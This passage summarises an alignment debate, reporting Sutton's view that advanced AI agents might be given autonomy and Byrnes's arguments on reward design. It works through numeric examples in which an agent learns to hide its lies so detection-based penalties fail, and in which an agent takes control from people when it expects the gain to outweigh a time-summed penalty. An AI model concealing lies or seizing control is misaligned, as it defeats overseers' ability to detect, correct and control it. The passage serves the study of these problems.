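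Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and his wider views suggest that they disagree about the aim as well as the method. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy. On that view, an agent that users can't fully steer isn't necessarily a failure.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes explains why measuring behavior more carefully may not be enough. A penalty for lying in practice punishes only the lies that somebody detects. Suppose a lie earns an agent a reward of 2, the penalty is 30 and one lie in ten is caught. The expected penalty is 3, so the agent does better by being honest. If it learns to hide its lies so that only one in a hundred is caught, the expected penalty falls to 0.3 and lying becomes the better choice. Byrnes thinks human social feelings avoid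 this problem because they respond to what people are thinking as well as to what they do, and he suggests looking for rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts. He has no finished design, and says nobody else has one either.

He also says that no ranking of final states can express some goals, such as people remaining in control. An agent that took control away and returned it at the end would reach the same final state as one that never took it. A reward summed over time can distinguish the two by giving 1 for every step at which people are in control. An agent that takes control for 40 of 100 steps then loses 40, but it will still take control if it expects to gain more than 40 by doing so.
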